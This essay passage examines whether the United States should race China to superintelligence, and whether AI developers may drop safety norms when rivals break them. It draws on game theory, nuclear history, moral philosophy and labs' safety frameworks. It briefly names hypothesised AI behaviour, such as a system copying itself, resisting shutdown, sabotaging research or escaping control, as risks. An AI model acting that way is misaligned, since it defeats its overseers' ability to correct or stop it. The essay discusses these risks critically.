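Bessent spoke as if China's plans were settled. In July 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in *Against racing to AGI* that there was no race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that is at least as good as the most competent humans at every cognitive task. Governments were investing fairly little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and many developers published their models' weights. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would expect little of this in a real race.

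They returned to the question with a third author in October 2026. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, found that China did not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it wanted to beat the United States to superintelligence. They pointed out that the US government had itself allowed Nvidia to ship powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They also quoted the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that American actors had created and promoted almost the whole story of a Chinese race for dominance. Much of the lobbying came from the technology industry, which benefits when officials believe the story.

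This evidence is limited because public behaviour cannot rule out a secret programme, and a country that follows closely behind may reach a capability without racing for it. KPBS reported that Chinese models were as capable as American ones by some measures. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) note in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

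But the adversary argument works only if China is likely to build dangerous AI regardless of what the United States does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that a country that races may convince its opponent that racing is the only way to avoid domination, and so cause the race it predicted. Gao's remark fits that pattern. What Chinese companies do while American companies press ahead is weak evidence of what they would do if the American companies stopped. Chinese companies will very likely match many American capabilities before long, but it is mostly a guess that they would go on to build superintelligence even if the American companies stopped.

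### What a lead would bring

Bessent's claim that "nothing else would matter" assumes that the winner would gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, enough superiority to dominate the world completely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being first would be enough. A country whose AI was at level 30 on some scale of capability might dominate a rival whose AI was at level 15, but probably not one whose AI was at level 29.

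Large leads are also hard to keep. On a common five-level security scale, AI companies reach level two or three, but stopping a determined state from stealing a model requires level five. A rival that falls far behind may resort to sabotage. The political scientist James Fearon argued in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that AGI would not end the nuclear powers' ability to destroy each other. If he is right, the loser of the race could still deter the winner from trying to conquer it.

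Supporters of racing reply that a small lead could grow quickly once AI systems begin to improve themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that rapid self-improvement also makes the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case it would not dominate anyone. This makes Chinese domination less likely, but only because loss of control, which is also a disaster, could happen instead. A rival could also do grave harm without total superiority, for example through cyberattacks. So a rival's lead may well cause serious harm, but there is much less reason to think the harm would be total.

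It is doubtful that building dangerous AI first would protect anyone if adversaries can copy it. On 8 September, US agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens, the units of text that models process, from American models since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly used the models' answers to train their own systems, a practice called distillation. China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless. If the accusations are true, an American developer that builds a dangerous capability and sells access to it may help an adversary get it sooner. Keeping the model inside the laboratory would prevent distillation but not theft.

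Patell and Guest argue that building first could even provoke a war, because adversaries who believed the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage might attack to prevent it, whether or not such an advantage was technically possible. They suggest that America should demonstrate "restraint", meaning a credible promise not to threaten other countries' survival with powerful AI, rather than a decision not to build it. Adversaries would have reason to doubt that promise, because the penalties for breaking it would look small beside the gains from domination, and the leaders who made it might change their minds or leave office before it mattered. Patell and Guest think the promise would be easier to believe if adversaries were unsure that America would gain such an advantage, because they would then need less reassurance.

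Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over seemingly harmless research, unless the other side's AI was evidently improving itself very fast. The political scientist Sarah Kreps, also writing for Perry World House, thinks faster development could make the world more stable, because the most dangerous time is the long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives. Her argument is reasonable if the danger comes from confusion about who is ahead, but if it comes from a correct belief that a rival is about to pull away, a shorter wait would leave less time to calm things down.

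Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead would improve safety depends on how the leader would use it. Rendall and colleagues object that China would have to not attack while America pulled ahead, and then either accept American terms or lose its weapons and government without unacceptable harm. The American government would also have to want a safety regime. In September 2026 the American president called the fears about AI "a hoax", so it is hard to believe that he would give up part of America's lead to make AI safer.

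### Whether safer means would do

Browne wants Britain to ban superintelligence at home and then build a coalition of states to prohibit it everywhere. A British ban alone would not restrain an adversary, so the proposal depends on the coalition. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum favour enforceable international agreements, with inspections and severe economic sanctions.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also consider deterrence. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that states should threaten to disable any rival's superintelligence project, by covert sabotage or cyberattack if possible and by missile strikes as a last resort. Unlike racing, such threats would slow everyone down. But the effect would fade as better algorithms made large data centres unnecessary. If well-guarded projects became immune to sabotage, only missiles would remain, and a mistaken belief about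 what a rival was training could start a nuclear war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure whether deterrence is worth the danger.

Agreements to limit AI development can be hard to verify. Writing in The New Indian Express, the policy specialist Aditya Sinha notes that the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground nuclear tests because other states could not detect them from a distance. He says a data centre training its own successor looks exactly the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. This is a serious problem for any limit on self-improvement, but less so for a ban on very large training runs, because they still need large computing clusters that inspectors could monitor fairly easily.

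Some measures need neither trust nor inspection. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that help prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have hurt Americans too. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing solutions to AI safety problems for the same reason. A country can also protect itself without building AI as dangerous as its adversary's. Bessent himself told Congress about Project Gold Eagle, through which the US Treasury collects and shares lessons on making systems resilient.

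The adversary argument assumes that no safer means would work. A government that has barely tried the alternatives cannot know that, although a defender of the argument can fairly say that none of those alternatives would stop a determined rival today.

### Weighing the dangers

An invented example shows what the final weighing depends on. Country A and its rival can each build a dangerous capability. If the rival builds and A holds back, A suffers a loss, D, of 20. If A builds, it avoids that loss but adds a probability, p, of a shared catastrophe that would cost it 1,000 (L). The expected cost of building is p × L. Leaving aside for now the danger from the rival's own programme, the costs to A are:

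| Country A's choice | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Builds, if p is 1% | 10 | 10 |
| Builds, if p is 3% | 30 | 30 |
| Holds back | 20 | 0 |

If the rival builds, A should build when the risk is 1%, because the expected loss of 10 is less than the 20 it would lose by holding back. At 3%, the expected loss rises to 30, so A should hold back. The break-even risk is D divided by L, or 2%. Two governments could agree on everything else and still reach opposite decisions because one put the risk at 1% and the other at 3%.

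Nobody can estimate the real risk that precisely. Browne notes that AI researchers have no calculation comparable to the one done before the first atomic test in 1945, when some scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They went ahead after calculating that this was extraordinarily unlikely.

The size of the loss matters as much. If a Chinese lead would be harmful but not decisive, D might be 8 rather than 20, and building would not be worthwhile even at 1%. If building prevented only half of a loss of 20, because the rival stole the model anyway, the benefit would be 10 and A would gain nothing.

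The answer also depends on whether the rival would have built anyway. Suppose the rival will certainly build if A does but might not if A holds back, and each programme has its own 1% chance of causing the catastrophe. A's expected loss from building is then 20, or 10 for each programme. Its expected loss from holding back is 30 if the rival builds and zero if it doesn't. Building is better for A only if the rival is more than two-thirds likely to build when A holds back. An official who says "China won't pause" is claiming to know that this probability is close to 100%.

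In the table, when the risk is 1%, each country does best by doing what the other does, like Bicchieri's norm followers. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, and Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that it describes a race to superintelligence better than the prisoner's dilemma does. The example becomes a prisoner's dilemma if A also places a value above 10 on being the only country with the capability. But then A would be building for supremacy, which a duty to defend its people does not require. "Whoever wins AI wins" could be an argument for building for defense or for supremacy.

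Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar argument with payoffs. They start with the payoffs as supporters of racing see them. Each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a side that races alone gets 4 and its opponent gets 0. They then lower the payoff for a mutual race to 1 because of its dangers, lower the lone racer's to 3 because the lead might not be decisive, and raise the payoff for mutual restraint to 5 because of what cooperation could achieve. With these changes, neither side gains by racing alone.

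The numbers only rank the outcomes. Even in the final version, a country whose rival races gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. This leaves a gap in their conclusion, because they decline to say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, since they think no rival is. They suggest, though, that human extinction might be much worse than domination by an adversary, which would make restraint the better choice even then, as in the 3% case in the invented example.

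Supporters of racing can also argue that it adds little danger, because safety researchers need the most capable models to study and to use as assistants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that doubling the speed of development halves the time researchers have with each generation of models. Tests for dangerous behaviour are also of little use if the race keeps a developer from stopping when a model fails them. These objections are convincing against an all-out race, but less so against a developer that builds one capability slowly and tightly restricts access to it.

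Finally, a shared catastrophe would also fall on people in countries that had no say in the decision. A government that counts only its own citizens' losses therefore underestimates L. Hendrycks and his co-authors recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might knowingly accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival.

### Four types of race

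Roussel and colleagues at KU Leuven, the Future of Life Institute and elsewhere turned this kind of reasoning into a general model in May 2026. A frontrunner and a laggard each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. Their choices depend on four quantities: the gap in capability between them; the winner's advantage, W, which runs from 0 to 1; the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence, C, measured against the value of winning safely, which is set at 1; and σ, the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. A winner that raced has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that paused has none. Roussel and colleagues estimated the 15% themselves, partly from surveys. In one survey, at least 38% of more than 2,700 AI researchers saw a 10% or greater chance of an extremely bad outcome.

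Racing against a rival that pauses improves a country's odds of winning by a factor of e^B, where B = 0.15/σ. With σ at 0.1, two equal rivals go from an even chance each to about 82% for the one that races. If P is a country's chance of winning when both make the same choice, it does best to pause in these conditions:

- If the rival pauses: C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^−B) × (1 − P) − 1.
- If the rival races: C ≥ (0.85W/0.15) × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1.

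Depending on which conditions hold for which country, the result is one of four types of race:

- In Safe Harmony, a catastrophe would be so costly that both pause.
- In Preemption, both race even if they expect it to end badly. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
- In Trust, both would rather pause together, but each fears pausing alone, so either joint pausing or joint racing can last.
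- In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

With σ at 0.1, the formulas give these minimum values of C:

| Country | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals, W = 1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Equal rivals, W = 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Frontrunner with a 90% chance, W = 1 | any value | 1.0 |
| Laggard with a 10% chance, W = 1 | 3.7 | 16.8 |

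Equal rivals in a winner-takes-all contest are therefore in Preemption if they think losing control would be less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good, and in Trust if they think it would be between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad. If the winner's advantage were smaller, a pause would be possible even if they thought losing control would be much less harmful. As Sinha observes, Trump's and Bessent's remarks imply the largest possible advantage, which leaves the least room for any agreement.

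Sinha reads Amodei's essay as describing Subversion, in which America slows down while chip controls keep China from overtaking it. Chip controls make China less likely to win a race, but the formulas suggest that they also give it less reason to stop. As the frontrunner's chance of winning rises from 50% to 90%, the cost at which the laggard would join a pause rises from 1.6 to 3.7.

The model is biased toward pausing because it treats a pause as slower development that is perfectly safe and can still win, while a real pause would guarantee neither safety nor winning. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control, citing open letters, polls and the safety institutes that several countries founded in 2023 and 2024. That evidence is mostly Western, and Trump's recent remarks suggest the opposite. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute,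 which campaigns for a prohibition. Leonard Dung co-wrote this paper and both papers against racing, so the three papers' agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate teams would be.

### The hydrogen bomb in 1949

The American government faced the adversary argument in the autumn of 1949. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb in August, earlier than most American officials had expected. Some scientists and politicians wanted a rapid effort to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful than the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, a group of leading scientists chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, whether to pursue such an effort.

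In its report of 30 October, the committee gave an all-out effort a better than even chance of success within five years. All eight members present opposed it. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wrote that the bomb might become a weapon of genocide and that nobody should ever produce it. They thought that refusing would give the United States "a unique opportunity of providing by example some limitations on the totality of war". The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon evil in any light, but wanted the United States to invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought that other countries could probably detect preparations for a test even without an inspection system.

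The six also answered the argument that the Russians might succeed in building a hydrogen bomb. "Our undertaking it will not prove a deterrent to them," they wrote, and even if only the Soviet Union had the weapon and used it, America could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. Their case therefore did not depend on the Soviet Union failing to build one. The committee also recommended making more and better atomic weapons as a safer alternative.

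The Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed, and considered it intolerable for the Soviet Union to have the hydrogen bomb when America did not. The Atomic Energy Commission split three to two against an all-out effort. President Harry Truman settled the matter on 31 January 1950, in a meeting with three advisers that lasted only a few minutes. According to later accounts, he asked whether the Russians could do it, heard that they could, and said that in that case there was no choice. His question covered only Soviet capability, not what difference a Soviet monopoly would make to a country with a large atomic arsenal or whether Moscow might accept a pledge.

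Later historical research on the Soviet programme supports Truman on the point he asked about. Soviet physicists were studying hydrogen weapons by 1946, and in 1948 a group that included Andrei Sakharov joined the work. Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness and pressed on. The United States tested a device of about ten megatons in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a smaller weapon of about 400 kilotons, partly powered by fusion, in August 1953, and its first full two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

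The committee's argument looks stronger on how much harm a Soviet lead would have done. In November 1952 the United States also tested an ordinary atomic bomb of 500 kilotons, more powerful than the weapon the Soviet Union tested the following year. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that America could have waited for evidence of Soviet progress and still caught up in time. That is a reasonable judgement, but York made it with hindsight, and nobody in Washington knew in January 1950 how far the Soviet scientists had got.

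Restraint over AI would in some ways be riskier than the restraint the committee proposed, because a secret training run leaves far fewer traces than a nuclear test. Nuclear weapons might also deter a cyberattack less well than atomic bombs would have deterred a hydrogen bomb. But building dangerous AI carries risks that building a hydrogen bomb did not. Browne fears that a superintelligent system could improve itself, copy itself or resist being switched off. Truman never offered the pledge that Fermi and Rabi proposed. Sakharov's account suggests that Stalin would have refused it or cheated, but the United States' atomic stockpile would have limited the risk of offering it.

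## Whether a norm still binds when rivals break it

Fermi and Rabi thought that the United States could probably detect a country that broke their proposed pledge. A breach would have raised the question of whether the pledge still bound the Americans. AI developers face the same question when they hold back a dangerous capability and a competitor does not. Many practise conditional restraint, which they will drop if rivals do not show restraint too. That may be prudent, but a rival's misconduct does not obviously cancel a developer's own duty.

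### Three rules and four cases

The blogger Scott Alexander took up this problem in *What Deontological Bars?*, published on Astral Codex Ten in 2026. A deontological bar is a rule one should not break even to bring about something good. Some people in AI safety who want to pause AI thought that helping any AI company, even the least irresponsible one, might cross such a bar. Some who work with the companies had similar doubts about mass political campaigns, which attract violent people and are hard to control.

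Alexander starts from the norm against assassinating elected leaders, even very bad ones who will cause thousands of deaths. A would-be assassin is probably wrong about the consequences, which may be chaos or tyranny. Even an assassin who is right should refrain, because far more people believe they can foresee the consequences than actually can, and the only stable arrangement is for all of them to refrain. The same reasoning applies to a developer who is sure that its own dangerous model will do more good than harm.

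He then tries three rules in turn:

- **The universal rule:** act as if everyone would follow the rule you are acting on.
- **The first-breaker rule:** do not be the first to break a norm that generally works.
- **The exploitation rule:** do not do what would be bad if everyone did it, unless the norm has broken down so badly that by keeping it you would cooperate while your enemy defects.

He tests them on assassination and three other cases. Ukraine could abolish its army, which would be wonderful if every country did the same and disastrous if Ukraine did it alone. Alexander could exaggerate the merits of a good charity on his blog to bring in donations. And someone could take a job as a concentration camp guard, expecting to get away with being only 90% as brutal as the average guard. The rules give these results:

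| Action | Universal rule | First-breaker rule | Exploitation rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assassinating a bad elected leader | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Keeping Ukraine's army | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted |
| Spreading misinformation for a good cause | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Working as a less brutal camp guard | Forbidden | Permitted | Debatable |

The universal rule fails because it would require Ukraine to disarm. The first-breaker rule would let Alexander mislead his readers, since plenty of bloggers already mislead theirs, but he still thinks he should not. It is also hard to tell when a norm has stopped working. There have been several attempts on President Trump's life, and Alexander doubts that even a successful one would justify retaliation, but someone eager to retaliate could easily convince themselves otherwise.

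The exploitation rule accounts for both cases. If Ukraine disarmed, its enemies would keep their armies and conquer it, whereas other bloggers' misinformation is not aimed at Alexander and does not guarantee that he will lose. He thinks he would still have to stay honest if dishonest competitors took 10% of his subscribers, but he cannot say how large a loss would release him from that duty, or whether any loss would.

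He is least comfortable with the case of the camp guard. He concludes that the norm against supporting AI companies is already "pretty thoroughly broken", so helping the most responsible one doesn't violate it, but he notices that the same reasoning would justify taking the guard's job. His exploitation rule, as worded, is stricter than this reasoning, since nobody exploits a person who turns the job down. But the result depends on how one describes the action. It would be terrible if everyone became a camp guard, yet the camp would be slightly better if every guard were less brutal than guards are now. "Building dangerous AI" and "building it more carefully than our rivals" can describe the same project, so a developer that may choose the description can pass the test too easily.

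How the exploitation rule applies to a developer depends on what the rival's breach does to it. A developer that loses 10% of its customers to a competitor with weaker safeguards is in much the same position as the honest blogger, while a country without defences against a hostile state's hacking model is closer to Ukraine. Alexander's example also depends on Ukraine's army being able to stop an invader. A rival's breach is a good excuse for matching it only if matching it is a form of defence, and releasing a second model that helps amateurs make pathogens does not protect anyone from the first.

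### What a broken promise leaves owed

Alexander's rules give a yes or a no, but the Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross allowed for something in between in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He thought people have several basic duties, including to keep promises, to make up for wrongs they have done, to help others and not to harm them. Each of these "prima facie" duties binds a person unless a weightier one conflicts with it. Someone who breaks a promise to meet a friend because they stopped to help the victims of an accident does the right thing, but the promise still counts for something. Ross thought such a person should feel compunction, though not shame, and has a duty "to make up somehow to the promisee" for breaking it.

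Ross also denied that doing slightly more good is enough to justify breaking a promise. If keeping it would bring one person 1,000 units of good and breaking it would bring another person 1,001, he thought the promise should be kept, and that only a much larger gain would justify breaking it.

On this view, a rival's breach is a new fact to weigh, and it may or may not be enough to justify breaking the norm. A developer that promised to withhold a model, but releases it because a rival released one, still owes the people who relied on the promise at least a warning and a return to the promise once the conflict has passed. A developer that never promised anything still has the duty not to harm people, which Ross considered stricter than the duty to help them. The people its model might hurt have done nothing to lose their claim to that protection, whatever a competitor did.

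Ross gave no formula for comparing duties and left the decision to judgement. Two honest executives could accept all of his theory and still disagree about whether to release the model. But his theory rules out treating the matter as closed once they have decided.

### If someone else will do it anyway

Developers can also argue that holding back would change nothing, because a rival will offer the same capability. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover distinguished this kind of excuse, that someone else will do it if I don't, from the excuse that my own contribution is too small to matter.

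Glover challenged the idea that a negligible share of a harm doesn't count. He imagined 100 armed bandits who raid a village where 100 people are about to eat lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's bowl, and each has plainly harmed someone. A week later the bandits have moral doubts, so each instead takes one bean from every bowl. Each bowl holds 100 beans, so no villager could notice the loss of one, but they all go hungry as before. Glover concluded that an imperceptible harm counts as a fraction of the perceptible harm to which it contributes. By this reasoning, twenty developers who each add a slight risk of catastrophe cannot all excuse themselves by saying their share is negligible.

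Glover was more sympathetic to the second thought. He judged actions by their consequences, and if another person would do exactly the same thing, refusing makes a difference only through side effects, such as the example it sets. Those side effects often matter, and people tend to assume too quickly that someone else would step in. But he rejected the absolute position he associated with the novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who was willing to let the lie come into the world "but not through me". Glover thought this could put one's own moral purity ahead of other people's lives.

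Bernard Williams had defended something closer to Solzhenitsyn's position two years earlier. In his example, George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, can get a job developing them. If he refuses, a more zealous chemist will take it and the research will go faster. If only consequences count, George should accept. Williams objected that this reasoning treats George only as a means of producing results. It leaves out his special responsibility for what he himself does and the commitments that make him who he is.

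Derek Parfit gave a different reply in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), one that does not depend on anyone's integrity. If two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him, neither person made a difference to whether he died, but both acted wrongly. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, even if it does none by itself. Two developers that release equally dangerous models could therefore both be at fault, even if each is right that the other's release would have caused the same harm anyway.

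Glover's more sympathetic case also fits AI less well than it first appears. The weapons laboratory has one vacancy, and George's refusal only changes who fills it. A second dangerous AI model, however, adds to the danger from the first. It gives attackers another set of safeguards to defeat and thieves another company to rob, and its developer may train a still more capable successor. The excuse that someone else will do it anyway works better for publishing information, since repeating what is already public reveals little.

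### The fission papers of 1939

In the months before the Second World War, nuclear physicists had to decide whether to keep their work on fission secret. German chemists had split uranium in December 1938. If each splitting atom released enough neutrons to split others, it might be possible to create a chain reaction and perhaps a bomb. On 2 February 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, then in New York, wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris that this might be extremely dangerous "in the hands of certain governments", and that he and others were considering whether to stop publishing. He promised to cable if they reached an agreement.

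*Scientists with a Secret* (1976), by the historian Spencer Weart, describes what followed. In March Szilard and Enrico Fermi, working in separate teams at Columbia University, found that splitting uranium did release neutrons. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* to establish the date of the discovery, but asked the journal not to print them yet. Fermi disliked secrecy and agreed reluctantly. Joliot-Curie's team had not joined any agreement, and published the same finding in *Nature* on 18 March.

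Szilard's friends tried to save the plan. Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris, proposing that journals register papers but delay printing them while friendly laboratories exchanged the results privately. In Britain, Patrick Blackett expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. Joliot-Curie answered on 5 April that the proposal was reasonable but came too late. He had received Szilard's letter but never the promised cable, and he had learned that the American press already knew about related experiments in Washington. The next day he cabled that his opinion was "to publish now".

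The Columbia papers appeared in April too, because Fermi saw no point in holding them back any longer. On 22 April the French team published an estimate that each split atom released 3.5 neutrons. The estimate was too high, but it made a chain reaction look likely. Two days later Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth, physical chemists in Hamburg, wrote to the German War Office about the possibility of nuclear explosives.

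The established norm among scientists was to publish, and Szilard's rule was still a proposal that a few people in one country had accepted, so Joliot-Curie did not break a working norm. But the way the proposal failed matters for any restraint that depends on rivals also holding back. Joliot-Curie wanted to be first, and he took a press report about somebody else's experiment as a sign that the Americans were not holding back. The physicists who were withholding the crucial result had no quick way to prove to him that they were doing so.

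Secrecy returned within about a year, under firmer arrangements. Joliot-Curie's team stopped publishing once the war began, and in October 1939 it deposited its work on chain reactions with the French Academy of Sciences in a sealed envelope. Some physicists in the United States kept publishing. In June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed the discovery of element 93, a step towards plutonium, and British scientists protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then persuaded American editors to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. Authors kept credit because the journals recorded when each paper arrived. Louis Turner's 1940 paper on using element 94 as a source of energy was not published until 1946.

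Breit's system was voluntary, like Szilard's, but now a few editors could prevent a breach, and the war had changed what physicists expected of one another. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals no longer published anything about fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project.

### The competitor clauses

Three of the leading AI developers have tried to decide in advance what they will do when a rival shows less restraint, and each has put a different answer in its safety framework.

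When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it wrote that it "may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It would first have to "rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has actually changed", acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and assess that it "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It would also have to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective" than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, still linked to the 2025 text as the policy the company was applying.

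Anthropic's policy used to contain a firmer promise. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic replaced that promise on 24 February 2026. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do whatever others do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

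An appendix lists what Anthropic will do in light of its competitors' conduct. Two of its commitments concern "highly capable" models, which cross the company's threshold for automating AI research:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, with "clear evidence" that no competitor soon will | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
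| It has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' safety, and delay until it does |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better precaution, which it could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

These situations leave a large gap. If several companies are close together and one of them is careless, Anthropic has neither a clear lead nor uniformly careful rivals, so the appendix does not require it to delay. Nor must it delay if it cannot tell how careful its rivals are. A norm of restraint is under the most pressure in that situation. Anthropic adds that it "would strongly consider" pausing in other cases. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the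 company has since paused the general release of new advanced models.

The appendix became a practical matter on 10 November 2026, when Anthropic told investors that it had met the automation threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company had said a day earlier that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold by itself. Whether Anthropic is about to have a "highly capable" model therefore depends on forecasts that outsiders cannot see.

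Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats other companies' conduct as part of the ordinary judgement of whether a model's risk is acceptable, not in a separate clause about competitors. When deciding whether to release a model that people could misuse, the company considers, among other factors, the capabilities and safeguards of other public models. If similar models have few safeguards, the company reasons, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". This makes the excuse that Glover examined part of a formal procedure. Google DeepMind applies it to misuse, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, but does not list other models' weak safeguards among the factors for releasing a model that can automate AI research. For both kinds of model, however, it may accept security that matches what others apply.

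The companies give much the same reason for these provisions. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". Google DeepMind writes that some of its precautions will protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". An Anthropic executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor reported that remark along with similar doubts from the heads of both companies. Anthropic also blamed politics, complaining that safety discussions "have yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level", as quoted in City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*.

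This reasoning is sound for some precautions and weak for others. If thieves can steal an equally capable model from a careless company, extra security at a careful one prevents little theft overall. But precautions against a company's own model sabotaging its research or escaping its control still prevent harm when no other company takes them.

The main difference between OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's is what each requires evidence for. OpenAI promises to keep its safeguards until it has confirmed that a rival's release has changed the risk. Anthropic promises to delay only once it has clear evidence of a lead, or strong evidence that its rivals are careful. When nobody knows what the rivals are doing, which is most of the time, only OpenAI's clause requires restraint.

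### What Anthropic's critics objected to

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, made the objection that Ross's theory would suggest. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it broke the old commitment in practice. But he argued that people had relied on the earlier promises, and that abandoning them made future trust harder, both between laboratories and between laboratories and governments. In a second article, he called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", partly because Anthropic can rewrite it at any time.

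Anthropic argues that keeping the promise would have made the world less safe, which is the kind of reason Ross thought could outweigh a promise. It has also done some of what Ross would say it owes, by explaining the change in public and accepting new duties to publish reports on the risks of its models. If it justifies going ahead by pointing to risks that other companies create anyway, its board and an independent trust must approve the report, which must also describe what the company did to seek regulation. Critics can fairly answer that Anthropic dropped the promise before the conflict had arisen, instead of keeping it until a rival's conduct forced the choice.

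The strongest public criticism came on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety published a short statement that ended by saying Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (The National, 2026) quotes the statement's central charge, that the company warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said the company was privately boasting to investors about the same technology. Dan Hendrycks, the head of the Center for AI Safety, argued that a company cannot convincingly present itself as safe while it weakens earlier commitments. *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (Exame, 2026) reports his argument and treats the February change as central to the accusation.

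The statement is hard to interpret as a sanction for breaking a norm. The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker and the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, but also Guillaume Verdon, a leading advocate of faster AI development, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of the rival company xAI. People who want AI to go faster presumably did not sign because Anthropic was building it too fast, but all the signatories could condemn hypocrisy. The statement also did not stop investors from backing Anthropic. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion and was worth about $1.5 trillion.

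This kind of criticism may also discourage other developers from making similar promises. Anthropic attracted it partly because it had once promised more than its competitors did. A company that never promised to pause cannot be accused of breaking that promise. If critics punish broken commitments more than missing ones, cautious executives will commit to less.

### How one breach spreads

Suppose that three developers, A, B and C, each test every new model for 12 weeks before release. Each has a policy of matching the least careful of its two rivals, judging by their previous releases. C then cuts its testing to four weeks, once, to beat a deadline, and follows the same policy as the others afterwards. The numbers are invented, but what happens next follows from the policies:

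| Release | A's testing | B's testing | C's testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 weeks | 12 weeks | 12 weeks |
| 2 | 12 weeks | 12 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 3 | 4 weeks | 4 weeks | 12 weeks |
| 4 | 4 weeks | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 5 | 4 weeks | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |

At the third release, A and B copy C's lapse and test for four weeks, while C returns to 12 weeks because it saw its rivals do so last time. At the fourth, C copies their short tests, and A and B keep theirs short because each has seen the other do the same. All three are now stuck at four weeks. None of them wanted this, and each can truthfully say that it is only matching its competitors. The short test becomes permanent because there is a third developer. With only two, as in the earlier example of Country A and its rival, they would alternate in running the short test.

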